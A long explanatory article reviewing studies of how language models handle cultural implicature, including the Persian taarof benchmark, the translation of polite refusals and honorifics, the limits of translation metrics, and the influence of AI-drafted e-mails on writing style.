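At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A visitor might say thank you and get out, but an Iranian passenger would recognise the offer as taarof, a custom of ritual offers, refusals and insistence, and insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this scene to introduce TaarofBench, a test of whether language models follow the custom.

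The taxi driver explicitly offers to waive the fare, and an accurate English translation would make the same offer. "It's Thursday" puzzles a house guest because it gives too little information to act on, whereas a visitor can act on the driver's offer and leave without paying someone who wanted the fare. Only a listener who knows the convention has reason not to take the offer literally.

In the listener's calculation described earlier, the driver's offer is weak evidence because drivers make it whether or not they mean it. The passenger has to rely on the prior, which is that most drivers want their money. Insisting on paying is also an easy way to check, since a driver who means the offer will repeat it. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes another case of taarof where repetition matters, in which a Persian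 guest refuses food twice and accepts the third offer, the "real" one.

A guide to Persian formulas would explain the taxi ride but not every case of taarof. An employee should at first decline when a boss gets up for coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" But if an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the CEO, declining could seem disrespectful. Both are offers of a drink at work, so the listener has to consider rank and what the drink means to the person offering it. Taarof therefore depends mainly on convention and partly on the situation, and both people can lose face.

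### How the test works

TaarofBench, published in September 2025, has 450 role-play scenarios. Sadr and colleagues collected 30 kinds of taarof from 15 academic and cultural works, wrote scenarios by hand, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 produce two variations on each. (They give the number of hand-written scenarios as both 100 and 150, but only 150 fits the total.) Five native Persian speakers reviewed the results. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place.

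Each scenario specifies a place, the user's role, the model's role, a short background, the user's remark and the expected response. The model sees everything except the expected response, and has to reply with the next turn in the conversation. The scenarios cover three stages of the ritual:

- Initiation (43.9%): the model has to begin the taarof.
- Recognition (25.5%): the model has to notice a formulaic offer and respond suitably, for instance by politely refusing an invitation.
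- Reciprocation (30.6%): the user begins, and the model has to keep the ritual going, for instance by insisting on paying a bill.

GPT-4 then received the scenario, the model's reply and the expected response, and judged, yes or no, whether the reply met the expectation. A model's score is its percentage of yes judgments.

### Scores for models and people

Sadr and colleagues tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and Dorna, a variant of that Llama model further trained on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who typically learned Persian at home in another country) and 11 non-Iranians.

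| | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Llama 3 scored highest of the models when taarof was expected, at 41.7%, about the same as the non-Iranians. In the scenarios in the right-hand column, directness is usually the right answer, so a model that accepted every offer would score well. The high scores there therefore don't show that the models could tell when taarof was out of place.

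Some of the non-Iranians' errors may have been deliberate. Participants sometimes avoided the Persian response because it felt rude or insincere to them. In one scenario, a guest has already turned down chocolate a couple of times, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." The guest is expected to accept, but one participant wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!" The test measures what people would say, so a wrong answer may not mean they misunderstood the custom.

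All five models did best on gifts. Sadr and colleagues suggest that this is because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also requires people to refuse a gift at first, so the pattern is more common in training text. The hardest topics were making requests and responding to compliments, where people are expected to be hesitant and modest.

The models' wrong replies were usually polite. Polite Guard, an Intel classifier that sorts text by politeness, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% followed taarof. In a typical failure, a co-worker offered a taste of lunch and the model replied that it would love to try some. The classifier was built to measure only how polite the wording is, and this reply is politely worded. A company that checks its chatbot with such a tool would not find out that the chatbot was breaking the custom.

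### The language of the prompt

The models did much better when Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian. On the scenarios that called for taarof, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0.

The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof but made little use of it in English, even though every English scenario stated that the conversation was in Iran. Deleting "in Iran" barely changed their scores, while Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna lost 4.5. A drop makes sense, because a passenger in an unnamed country has no particular reason to expect taarof. The larger models therefore took their cue from the language of the conversation rather than the name of the country. This is unfortunate for travellers, since a visitor who asks for help in English needs the custom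 explained more than an Iranian does.

A model might still explain taarof correctly if a visitor asked about it directly. Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested seven small open models on Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. The models averaged 77% on factual questions and 55% on questions that required them to apply a custom to a situation. The two sets contain different questions, so part of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty.

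Extra Persian training did not help on TaarofBench, where Dorna scored 40.7%, a point below the Llama model it came from. Sakhaeirad and colleagues found a larger difference with its successor, Dorna2, a Persian-trained version of Llama 3.1. They gave models pairs of scenes and asked whether the people had acted according to Persian tradition. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters the room, and the younger relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats. Llama 3.1 rejected 73% of the violations and Dorna2 rejected 30%, but Dorna2 accepted 91% of the correct behaviour, against 63% for Llama 3.1. The averages are 68% for Llama 3.1 and about 61% for Dorna2, so the Persian training mostly made the model more likely to accept any scene, and only somewhat worse at telling correct behaviour from violations.

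### Teaching the custom to a model

Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach taarof to the same Llama 3 model. They used 345 scenarios for training and the other 105 for testing. They kept each hand-written scenario and its variations in the same set so that no test item was a reworded training item.

The researchers fine-tuned the model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on good answers. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same scenario, one good and one bad, and learns to make the good one more likely. The 532 training examples came from the five models' own replies, sorted into appropriate and inappropriate, and from GPT-4 replies that the researchers filtered by hand. For comparison, they also gave the unchanged model 12 worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic.

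| Llama 3 on the 105 test scenarios | Taarof called for (78) | Taarof out of place (27) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the improvements as 21.8% for supervised fine-tuning and 42.3% for DPO. These are percentage-point gains over the unchanged Llama 3 on the 78 test scenarios that called for taarof, where DPO more than doubled the score. Over all 105 scenarios, the gains were 20.0 and 33.3 points.

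Supervised fine-tuning scored 59.0%, and adding 12 worked examples to the prompt scored 57.6% without any training. The difference is a single scenario out of 78. The fine-tuned model had largely memorised its training material, scoring 93.5% on the training scenarios that called for taarof.

The model trained with DPO came close to the native speakers' 81.8%, but the comparison overstates its performance. It scored only 68.4% on the scenarios it had trained on, and models don't normally do better on unfamiliar material, so the test scenarios were probably easier for it. Its score over training and test scenarios together was about 71%. The test set is also smaller than it looks, because its 105 scenarios are three versions each of 35 situations. Taarof would be out of place in only nine of those situations.

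The model had probably seen most of the test's rules in training, since the 150 hand-written scenarios cover 30 kinds of taarof, or about five scenarios per kind. The test therefore shows that the model can apply a learned rule to a new situation, such as insisting on paying for popcorn after learning to insist on paying for dinner, but not that it can work out a rule it wasn't taught.

After DPO, some of the model's replies followed taarof but didn't suit the situation. Before training, when a professor pointed a student to the better chair, the model playing the student said thank you. After training, it replied, "No, no, professor, you're too kind. You should sit first." At a cinema, however, the trained model insisted on buying a friend's popcorn because "You're a guest in our home", and GPT-4 passed that reply too.

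Training also raised the model's scores on test scenarios where taarof was out of place, so the model had not learned to refuse everything, at least in Iran. But every training scenario was set in Iran, and Sadr and colleagues report no test of how the fine-tuned models behave elsewhere. The models could now mistake sincere offers for taarof, for example by insisting on paying after a friend in Toronto offers to treat them.

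### One expected answer and an AI judge

Each scenario has one expected response, which Sadr and colleagues took from the literature on taarof. Native speakers gave that response in about 82% of the scenarios that called for taarof, and agreed with each other 88.5% of the time across all the scenarios they answered. Some of them may have misjudged the custom, but Iranians also differ in how much taarof they practise, and a scenario may have several acceptable replies. A model that answered like a typical Iranian would therefore score about 82% on the scenarios that called for taarof, and one that scored 100% would follow the literature more closely than Iranians do.

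Some scenarios are also odd. In one, a professor at an Iranian university invites students home for Thanksgiving dinner. Such mismatches are a risk of having an American company's model write most of the material.

The yes-or-no verdicts don't show why a model gave the right reply. To test for gender effects, Sadr and colleagues made 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender. GPT-4o gave the expected reply 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. The reasons the models gave were often stereotypes. When a female co-worker offered some of her lunch, GPT-4o declined on the grounds that sharing food was inappropriate "especially given our genders". Taarof calls for refusing a first offer, so a judge checking only for a refusal would pass the reply, although it might well offend the co-worker.

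To check the judge, the researchers labelled 50 replies themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 94% of them. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. Later work in Persian found lower agreement. In *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 marked its own short answers to questions about everyday life in Iran, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 82% of the time. When it disagreed with them, it was usually too strict. The annotators agreed with one another only 80% to 86% of the time, so a human judge might not have done much better.

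These judging errors are too small to produce the 40-point gap between the models and native speakers. They matter more for the fine-tuning results, because GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies, helped label others, and then graded the test. DPO may have partly taught the model what GPT-4 accepts as taarof.

Each scenario also requires only one reply, whereas practising taarof includes knowing when to stop refusing. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) points out that taarof is one very particular type of interaction in one culture. A high score would not show that a model could recognise a polite refusal in Japanese.

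### Newer models

The five models are now about two years old, and nobody seems to have published a retest on models from 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, still cites the 2025 result as evidence about frontier models. The strongest models do well on newer benchmarks of implied meaning, but those benchmarks don't cover taarof.

The closest evidence comes from Iranmanesh and colleagues, who tested models released in 2025 on 535 short-answer questions about Iranian social norms, asked in Persian. With GPT-5 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 each scored 42% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 38%. DeepSeek V3, the same model family that Sadr and colleagues tested, scored 44%. (A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, puts 14 of the 15 models exactly five points higher. Two independent measures would be very unlikely to differ so evenly, so the judge's scores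 are the safer ones.)

On everyday knowledge about Iran, by contrast, the newer models were far ahead, with 82% for Opus 4.1 and 46% for DeepSeek V3. This could mean that social norms are harder to learn than facts about food or holidays. It could also result from the marking, because each question about norms has one accepted answer, averaging fewer than three words, while the everyday questions have nearly four accepted answers on average. Iranmanesh and colleagues report no human scores on the norm questions, so it is unclear how many good answers were marked wrong.

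Repeating the taarof test on current models would be easy, since Sadr and colleagues have released their scenarios and code. But a high score would now be harder to interpret, because the data used to train models since September 2025 may include the scenarios and expected responses.

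## Translating what is implied

A translator who knows about taarof has to decide how much of that knowledge to put into an English version of the taxi driver's offer, and the same decision comes up with any hint. The translator can keep the hint, spell out what the speaker meant, or keep the hint and add a note.

### Three versions of one refusal

Suppose a woman in Delhi sends the polite Hindi refusal *dekhte hain, try karungi*, from the test by Singh and colleagues, to a colleague in Manchester who has invited her to dinner on Saturday, and a program translates it in one of these ways:

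- Keep the hint: "Let's see, I'll try."
- Spell it out: "No, I can't come."
- Add a note: "Let's see, I'll try. (In Hindi, this is often a polite way to decline.)"

With the first version, the host may well set a place for her. Some English speakers also decline with "I'll try", so the host might take the hint, but a host who misses it will think she is unreliable when she doesn't come on Saturday. This version does let her change her mind and come, and nobody can accuse her of being rude.

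With the second version, the host knows how many people to cook for. But the woman never wrote "no". She chose words that let the host understand a refusal without either of them mentioning it, and if the host complained, she could say that she had meant to try. The translation removes that protection without her knowledge and gives the host a flat refusal under her name. It is also wrong whenever a speaker who uses the phrase does intend to try.

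Human interpreters sometimes state what a speaker only implies. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), which draws lessons for software from research on interpreters, gives the example of a speaker who answers a party invitation with "I have to work", which the interpreter renders as "No, I have to work." The added "No" does the speaker little harm, because the refusal was hardly in doubt and the polite reason remains.

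The third version gives the host the most information. The woman can still deny having refused, since the suggestion comes from the translator. But she doesn't know that the host has read an explanation of her phrase, so her position is weaker than she thinks. A note saying "She is declining" would have the same fault as the second version, whereas a note about how people use the phrase leaves the judgment to the host, who knows her. Notes also take time to read, which a live conversation may not allow.

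A translator can also replace the hint with one that English readers recognise, such as "I'd love to, but Saturday might be tricky." Tenzer and colleagues call this aim functional equivalence, meaning that the translation has the same social effect as the original. This substitution probably serves both people best if the translator has understood the reply correctly. If the translator has misunderstood it, the substitution hides the mistake, because the host no longer has the original wording to interpret.

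Deniability matters more when the hint is an accusation. One test sentence in *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that has models translate sentences into another language and back, begins "I'm not saying he lied, but the figures he presented don't quite match". The translation has to keep both the accusation and the denial. Calling the man a liar could get the writer sued, while reporting only a discrepancy would lose the warning.

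Translators must sometimes choose among a phrase's possible meanings. According to *LQM* (2026), a scheme for classifying translation errors, the Arabic for "God willing" can mean "hopefully", "maybe" or "even if". If someone uses it to answer an invitation, a translator who writes "hopefully" has decided how likely the speaker is to come. "God willing" leaves that open, but an English reader may take it only as a sign of piety.

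### English e-mails in Japanese

The study behind the "It is possible" example tested translation in the other direction, from writers who tend to be explicit to readers who expect more cushioning. American employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional e-mails from a subordinate to a supervisor. They asked for a deadline extension, declined an after-hours event, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for sending incorrect data and gave thanks for an approval. Tenzer and colleagues then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, translate each one with three prompts:

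- The plain prompt only asked for a translation into Japanese.
- The audience prompt gave the model the role of an experienced business translator, identified the sender as an American subordinate and the reader as a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, natural tone.
- The instructional prompt added a paragraph on Japanese business etiquette, covering titles, honorifics, opening and closing formulas, frequent apologies and the avoidance of direct refusals.

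The lead author trained a native Japanese speaker to label the wording of every version with an established scheme for comparing speech acts across languages. The table shows how often selected features appeared in each set of five e-mails.

| Feature | English originals | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Instructional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
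| Phrasing centred on the writer ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensifiers, as in a deeper apology | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Apology before an imposition | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mild hints | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Names changed the most. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the American first names and attached the suffix *-san* or *-sama*. It switched to surnames with the audience prompt, and with the instructional prompt it added the supervisor's job title and signed with the sender's full name. Even with the plain prompt, it dropped "I" almost everywhere, as Japanese writers do.

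Directness barely changed. The instructional prompt stated that Japanese businesspeople avoid direct refusals, yet the coders found only one mild hint in all fifteen translations, and it came from the audience prompt. Each set contained only four to six phrases that they could rate for directness, so a modest trend would have been hard to detect. On this evidence, GPT-4.5 made the e-mails more courteous but no more high-context in Hall's sense, because they stated about as much of the message explicitly as before.

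Some of the added courtesy changed the content. In the request for more time, the American writer explains that a colleague's dashboard is out of date and promises to learn its update schedule. With the instructional prompt, GPT-4.5 added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor might recognise this as conventional politeness, but it is also a written admission of fault. The writer never made that admission and, not knowing Japanese, could not spot it.

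Fifty native Japanese speakers rated all fifteen translations for politeness, directness and formality. On a seven-point scale of appropriateness, the plain translations averaged 5.52, the audience versions 5.72 and the instructional versions 5.83. Both gains over the plain prompt were statistically significant, but the difference between the two longer prompts was not. Willingness to do what the e-mail asked rose from 5.41 to 5.64 with the full instructions.

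These gains are small. The largest, 0.31 points, is a little over a third of a standard deviation, and the plain translations already scored well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Each person rated all three versions of every e-mail, which makes small differences easier to detect. The study included no e-mails written by Japanese employees, so it is unclear how much higher a translation could have scored.

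The raters saw only the Japanese text, so they could judge whether an e-mail sounded right but not whether it matched the original. A translation that obscured a disagreement with apologies could still have scored well. Tenzer and colleagues conclude that users can get noticeably better translations by adding one line of cultural context. The audience prompt was longer than that and explicitly asked for politeness, so the improvement may be due as much to that request as to naming the reader's culture.

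### Dropped pronouns and honorifics

With dropped pronouns, as in the shopkeeper's *omatase shimashita*, the translator often can't leave things unsaid, because a natural English sentence needs a subject.

Li, Chen and He (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, tested how well seven models supply missing pronouns when translating Chinese into English. Two native Chinese speakers fluent in English judged 120 sentences. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, translated 43.6% of the missing pronouns correctly, and the smallest, Qwen3-4B, translated 35.3% correctly. The difference was not statistically reliable, so size alone seems to help little.

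These scores are surprisingly low for models that translate Chinese well in general. Li and colleagues report no score for human translators judged in the same way, and that comparison would help show how strict the judges were. They also used the cheaper "mini" versions of OpenAI's models, and stronger models have come out since.

Japanese presents the same problem. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, describes systems that give a person the wrong gender in English or swap who did what to whom. When translating into Japanese, systems often choose a form that is too casual or use honorifics wrongly, since English verbs do not mark these levels of formality and respect.

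A wrong honorific can make a translation lose what the speaker implied. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) tested ten translation systems on lines from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. In one Bengali line, a superior puts pressure on a subordinate with a sarcastic question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro translated it into Korean with polite verb endings, which made the question read as sincere. The same model translated a chat between Korean friends into formal Arabic and used masculine forms for a speaker who was a woman.

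### Why translation scores miss these failures

Developers mostly judge translation systems with automatic metrics, many of which measure how closely a translation resembles a human translator's version, called the reference. For the Hindi refusal, if the reference is "Let's see, I'll try", the literal version gets a perfect score and "No, I can't come" scores lower, even if the host would find that more useful. If the reference is "I'm afraid I can't", then "No, I can't come" scores higher. On such metrics, a system scores well mostly by making the same choice as the human translator.

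Other metrics need no reference and estimate quality from the source and the translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, found through manual checks that automatic metrics usually agree with human judgments. But the metrics are poor at detecting the wrong register (level of formality) and tend to give literal translations higher scores.

Singh and colleagues compared COMET, a widely used translation metric, with human judgment on 416 translations from four Indian languages. One native speaker per language rated from 1 to 5 how well each translation preserved what the speaker intended. In one Malayalam message, someone at a station writes "Don't come here; stay where you are", and the model translated the first part as "Come here". The translation scored 0.78 on COMET, close to the best model's average of 0.81, but the human rater gave it 1. A Punjabi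 warning that Surinder is a fool whose advice nobody should take was translated as a remark that someone was foolish to ignore Surinder's advice. It scored 0.76 on COMET, and the Punjabi rater also gave it 1.

Singh and colleagues conclude that automatic scores alone are not enough, especially for implicature and for words like "here" and "tomorrow". Their figures support only a milder conclusion. COMET's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.86 across all the translations and only slightly less, at 0.83, for implicature. The four mismatches they print are all mistakes about who did something, when, or whether it happened, and none involves a hint translated too literally.

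A high correlation can hide a metric's weakness. If half the translations come from a poor system and half from a good one, a metric that only tells the two systems apart will correlate well with human ratings. Haznitrama and Oh checked for this with 5,624 subtitle lines. For each line, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist, averaging 16 yes-or-no questions, about whether a translation kept the meaning, the speaker's purpose and tone, and the right social manner. It then scored every system's translation against the checklist. Across all ten systems, the metric CometKiwi had a correlation of 0.32 with the checklist scores, but within each of the two strongest systems the correlation was close to zero.

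Gemini 3.1 Pro's own translations show how little the metrics distinguish among good translations. Haznitrama and Oh found that 10% to 12% of the translations in the quarter that each of four metrics scored highest met no more than 60% of their checklists. Most of the translations in each metric's lowest-scoring quarter, 62% to 70%, met at least 90%.

That standard is doubtful. The same model wrote the questions, judged the answers and produced some of the translations, although tests with two other models as judges found no sign that it favoured its own work. Native speakers agreed with its verdicts about 75% of the time. The researchers estimate that, for translations into Korean, Indonesian and Bengali, people would have passed 12 to 19 percentage points more of the criteria than the model did. The model was strictest about tone and social manner, where it also found most of the failures,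 so it probably failed some acceptable translations.

### Prompting a model to explain

Haznitrama and Oh also came closest to testing the third option, the added note. They gave seven models about 1,090 difficult lines with four different prompts and measured the share of the checklist that each translation met:

| Prompt | Average | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Translate literally | 36.4% | 40.3% |
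| Translate literally, with a description of the scene | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| Consider purpose, audience, tone and culture | 49.0% | 64.1% |
| Convey intent, with notes on both cultures and clarifications in brackets | 51.3% | 75.2% |

The last prompt told the model to make implied cultural context explicit when the reader needed it. It nearly doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, but two smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash, did better with the third prompt. Long instructions seem to mainly help models strong enough to use them.

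The size of the gain is hard to interpret. The literal prompts told the model not to adapt the tone, which most people asking for a translation wouldn't do, so the starting point is artificially low. The checklists and the last prompt also drew on the same cultural notes, so the translator had a preview of what the judge would look for. Because that prompt changed several things at once, the results can't show whether the bracketed notes helped. No one asked the speakers whether they wanted their hints explained.

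### Systems that flag misunderstandings

People writing in a shared language can also misread hints, and a program that monitors their messages could warn them. Abbaschian argues that misunderstandings do the most damage when neither side notices them, and that AI systems that rewrite or relay messages make unnoticed misunderstandings more likely by removing the cues that would reveal them. Abbaschian also cites research showing that people are less likely to ask for clarification when they know they are talking to a machine.

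Two studies from 2025 tested GPT-4o as this kind of reader. Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025), in *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know*, wrote eight short exchanges, half of which they considered to breach one side's cultural norms. They varied the age, gender and nationality of the two people to produce 512 versions, and asked the model to say in one word whether a "cross-cultural violation" had occurred.

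GPT-4o caught 92 of the 256 violations (36%) and raised one false alarm in the 256 harmless versions. The reported "specificity" of 98.92% is the share of alarms that were correct, 92 out of 93. The model caught 67% of the violations involving power distance (how far people accept unequal rank) and 5% of those involving uncertainty avoidance (how much they prefer clear rules to ambiguity).

GPT-4o may have been right about some of the exchanges it "missed". In one, a person doesn't want to pitch an idea yet for fear of embarrassment, and a colleague replies, "You shouldn't be so worried about it." GPT-4o flagged no violation in 62 of the 64 versions. Weng and colleagues count these as errors, but they didn't ask anyone from the countries concerned whether the reply would offend them, and many people would probably find it kind.

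They also point out that GPT-4o never flagged an exchange between an Indian and a Mexican, and suggest that it may have had too little training data from those countries. But this pair appeared only in the exchanges about uncertainty avoidance, where the model flagged almost nothing. At its average rate there, it would have caught one or two of the pair's 32 cases, so zero is not surprising. The effect of age is more troubling. The model caught 47% of violations between two middle-aged people but 25% when a younger person wrote first to an older one, though the words were the same.

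A warning system would also have to work even though misunderstandings are fairly rare. Suppose one exchange in a hundred contains a real violation. At the rates in this study, a program that read 1,000 exchanges would catch about four of the ten violations and raise about four false alarms, so about half its warnings would be wrong. The false-alarm rate is based on a single case, so the real proportion of wrong warnings could be much lower or higher.

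The other study used text that people had written for their own purposes. For *Reading between the Lines*, Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025) asked 50 readers in India, Mexico and the United States to mark anything they didn't understand in English reviews from the book site Goodreads. They found that 83% of the reviews contained at least one passage that was difficult for cultural reasons, such as the Indian term "topper" for a top student. (The paper gives the number of reviews as both 57 and 60.) That percentage is inflated because the researchers had used an earlier model to pick reviews likely to contain unfamiliar references. When each reader's response to each review is counted separately, only a third included a culturally difficult passage.

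Saha and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to identify the passages that a reader from a given country would find difficult. Of the passages it flagged, 49% matched ones that readers had marked, and it found 65% of those the readers had marked. Its performance was similar for all three countries. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the readers. On culturally difficult passages, agreement between readers from the same country was only 0.11 to 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so no single list could have matched all their choices.

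This study covers a different problem from the one the host in Manchester had. A reader who doesn't know what a "topper" is knows that something is missing and can look it up. The host understands every word of "Let's see, I'll try", so would have marked nothing. Asking readers what confuses them can't reveal the hints they took literally, which are the ones where a warning would be most useful.

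### Evidence from real use

Very little of this evidence comes from people communicating for their own purposes. Tenzer and colleagues measured what raters said they would do after reading a fictional e-mail. In Haznitrama and Oh's conversations, small language models played the people receiving the translations. Weng and colleagues based their exchanges on interviews with people who had recently lived abroad, but wrote the dialogue themselves.

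Saha and colleagues come closest because they used real reviews and real readers, although they paid the readers to take part. Some of the team have since built Culturally Yours, a tool that helps people look up cultural references on web pages. MBZUAI's *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025), an article from the university where most of them work, describes the tool but gives no results from its users.

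Weng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which some social media users avoided posting in their native language because machine translation handled connotations badly. A test that starts from a finished message would miss this behaviour, because it happens before anything is translated.

In a more direct test, pairs of colleagues would negotiate through a translator, some with notes and some without, and researchers would then ask each person separately what the other had agreed to.

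## Drafting messages on people's behalf

A translator starts from a message that someone has already written. Gmail and Outlook can now write an e-mail from a short prompt, so there may be no earlier version showing how the sender would have put it. If the draft's politeness conventions differ from the sender's, the recipient sees only those in the draft.

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, tested what people do with such drafts. They registered their hypotheses before collecting any data. Their final sample was 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees, who each wrote three e-mails, in their own language, to an imaginary boss they had worked with for years:

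- asking for three days' leave that week for a close friend's wedding, when the boss normally refuses late requests
- objecting to the boss's plan to change how the team collects data halfway through a project
- declining to lead a client proposal because of two other deadlines

Everyone wrote the first e-mail unaided. For the other two, participants could click a button for a ready-made draft, which was low-context for one e-mail and high-context for the other. They could edit the draft or ignore it.

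In the low-context draft of the leave request, the employee writes that missing the wedding "is truly not an option for me" and promises to hand over urgent work. In the high-context draft, the employee apologises five times, calls the request selfish and "humbly" asks for permission.

A bilingual coder then counted 20 types of marker in the finished e-mails, using English translations of the Japanese ones. Eight types, such as hedges, rhetorical questions and implied refusals, indicate indirectness. The other twelve, such as apologies, thanks and "Would it be possible to...?", soften an imposition. An e-mail's score is the number of markers per 100 words.

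The unaided Japanese e-mails scored significantly higher than the American ones. With a draft, both groups moved towards the draft's style:

| | Low-context draft | High-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers, change from unaided e-mail | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American writers, change from unaided e-mail | −0.53 | +4.90 |
| Japanese writers, share of final words taken from the draft | 87% | 90% |
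| American writers, share of final words taken from the draft | 95% | 94% |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts are more disruptive when they don't match the writer's culture.

### Why the mismatched drafts moved people further

Copying alone would produce most of this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the low-context draft has 5 markers per 100 words and the high-context draft has 10, while Americans writing unaided use 6 and Japanese use 9. Suppose also that each finished e-mail is 90% draft and 10% the writer's own style. With the high-context draft, the Americans' rate rises by 3.6 to 9.6 and the Japanese rate rises by 0.9 to 9.9. With the low-context draft, the Americans' rate falls by 0.9 and the Japanese rate falls by 3.6.

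Everyone in this example is equally easy to influence and moves 90% of the way to the draft. The mismatched draft shifts people four times as far only because it is further from where they started.

The real data look much like this. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional marker in a person's unaided e-mail went with 0.93 fewer markers of change, so the score of the finished e-mail hardly depended on how that person wrote alone. (A single e-mail about a different situation is a rough sample of anyone's style, and that roughness pushes the figure in the same direction.)

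The significance tests don't isolate an effect of mismatch either. They show that the draft affected the e-mails within each group, and that it affected the Americans' e-mails more. The Americans' scores differed by 5.43 markers between drafts, and the Japanese writers' by 3.93. If both groups had copied the drafts, and translation had kept the density of markers the same, the two figures would be about equal. The Japanese writers apparently edited some of the difference away, and they added more words to the low-context draft than to the high-context one. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a Japanese employee risks more by sending a superior an e-mail that isn't deferential enough than an American does by sending one that is too polite. If so, the mismatch made the Japanese writers more careful.

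The copying figure measures the share of the final e-mail that came from the draft, so someone who deleted half the draft and added nothing would still score 100%. The low-context leave request asks for Wednesday to Friday, although the employee in the scenario is travelling from Thursday evening to Sunday. The study doesn't report how many writers corrected the dates, which would show how closely they read the draft.

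### What the markers count

Most of the markers measure courtesy, not how much meaning a message leaves to the situation. Both requests for leave give the reason, the timing and the boss's policy, so the boss learns about as much from either. The drafts declining the proposal come closer to Hall's distinction. The low-context draft contains "I can't accept", while the high-context draft contains "I find it difficult to take this on at this time", the kind of refusal that a foreign reader can miss. But the next sentence is a request that the boss consider someone else, which removes most of the doubt.

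The difference between the unaided e-mails came mainly from intensifiers such as "sincerely", polite forms of request, and apologies, all of which are on the courtesy list. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Japanese employees write to a superior more apologetically than Americans do, but it provides little evidence about whether they leave more unsaid. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that indirectness and softening are hard to separate and chose to add them together.

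The design also favoured a large effect. The researchers generated 54 drafts with three models, using English and Japanese prompts, and kept the scenarios and drafts with the greatest contrast, openly aiming to give the drafts the best chance of changing people's writing. All three high-context drafts came from Japanese prompts and all three low-context ones from English prompts, and the team translated them for the other group. Some American participants therefore received a draft that opened "Thank you for your hard work", a routine greeting in Japanese offices. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese would usually get something closer to the matched version, so the shift of 3.70 is probably larger than most people would experience.

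The analysis also excludes people who didn't ask for both drafts, which removed 3 of 89 Japanese participants but 50 of 139 Americans. Some of the Americans who asked for neither said that their own words felt more genuine or that they didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The American results therefore apply only to people willing to use a draft, and the average effect on all the Americans would have been smaller.

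Despite these caveats, the main result holds that people who use a draft mostly send it, and its style largely replaces their own, even in an awkward e-mail to a boss. This happened in both countries and in both directions, so it can't be explained by people writing differently in their second and third e-mails. The experiment doesn't establish that a foreign style has any special influence.

### Indian and American writers

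*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with a lighter form of help. In it, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short texts in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an e-mail asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, about half of them saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept with a keystroke.

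Those suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most Indians ignored these and wrote about what they liked, but the details they gave changed. One Indian writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another with suggestions described family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth.

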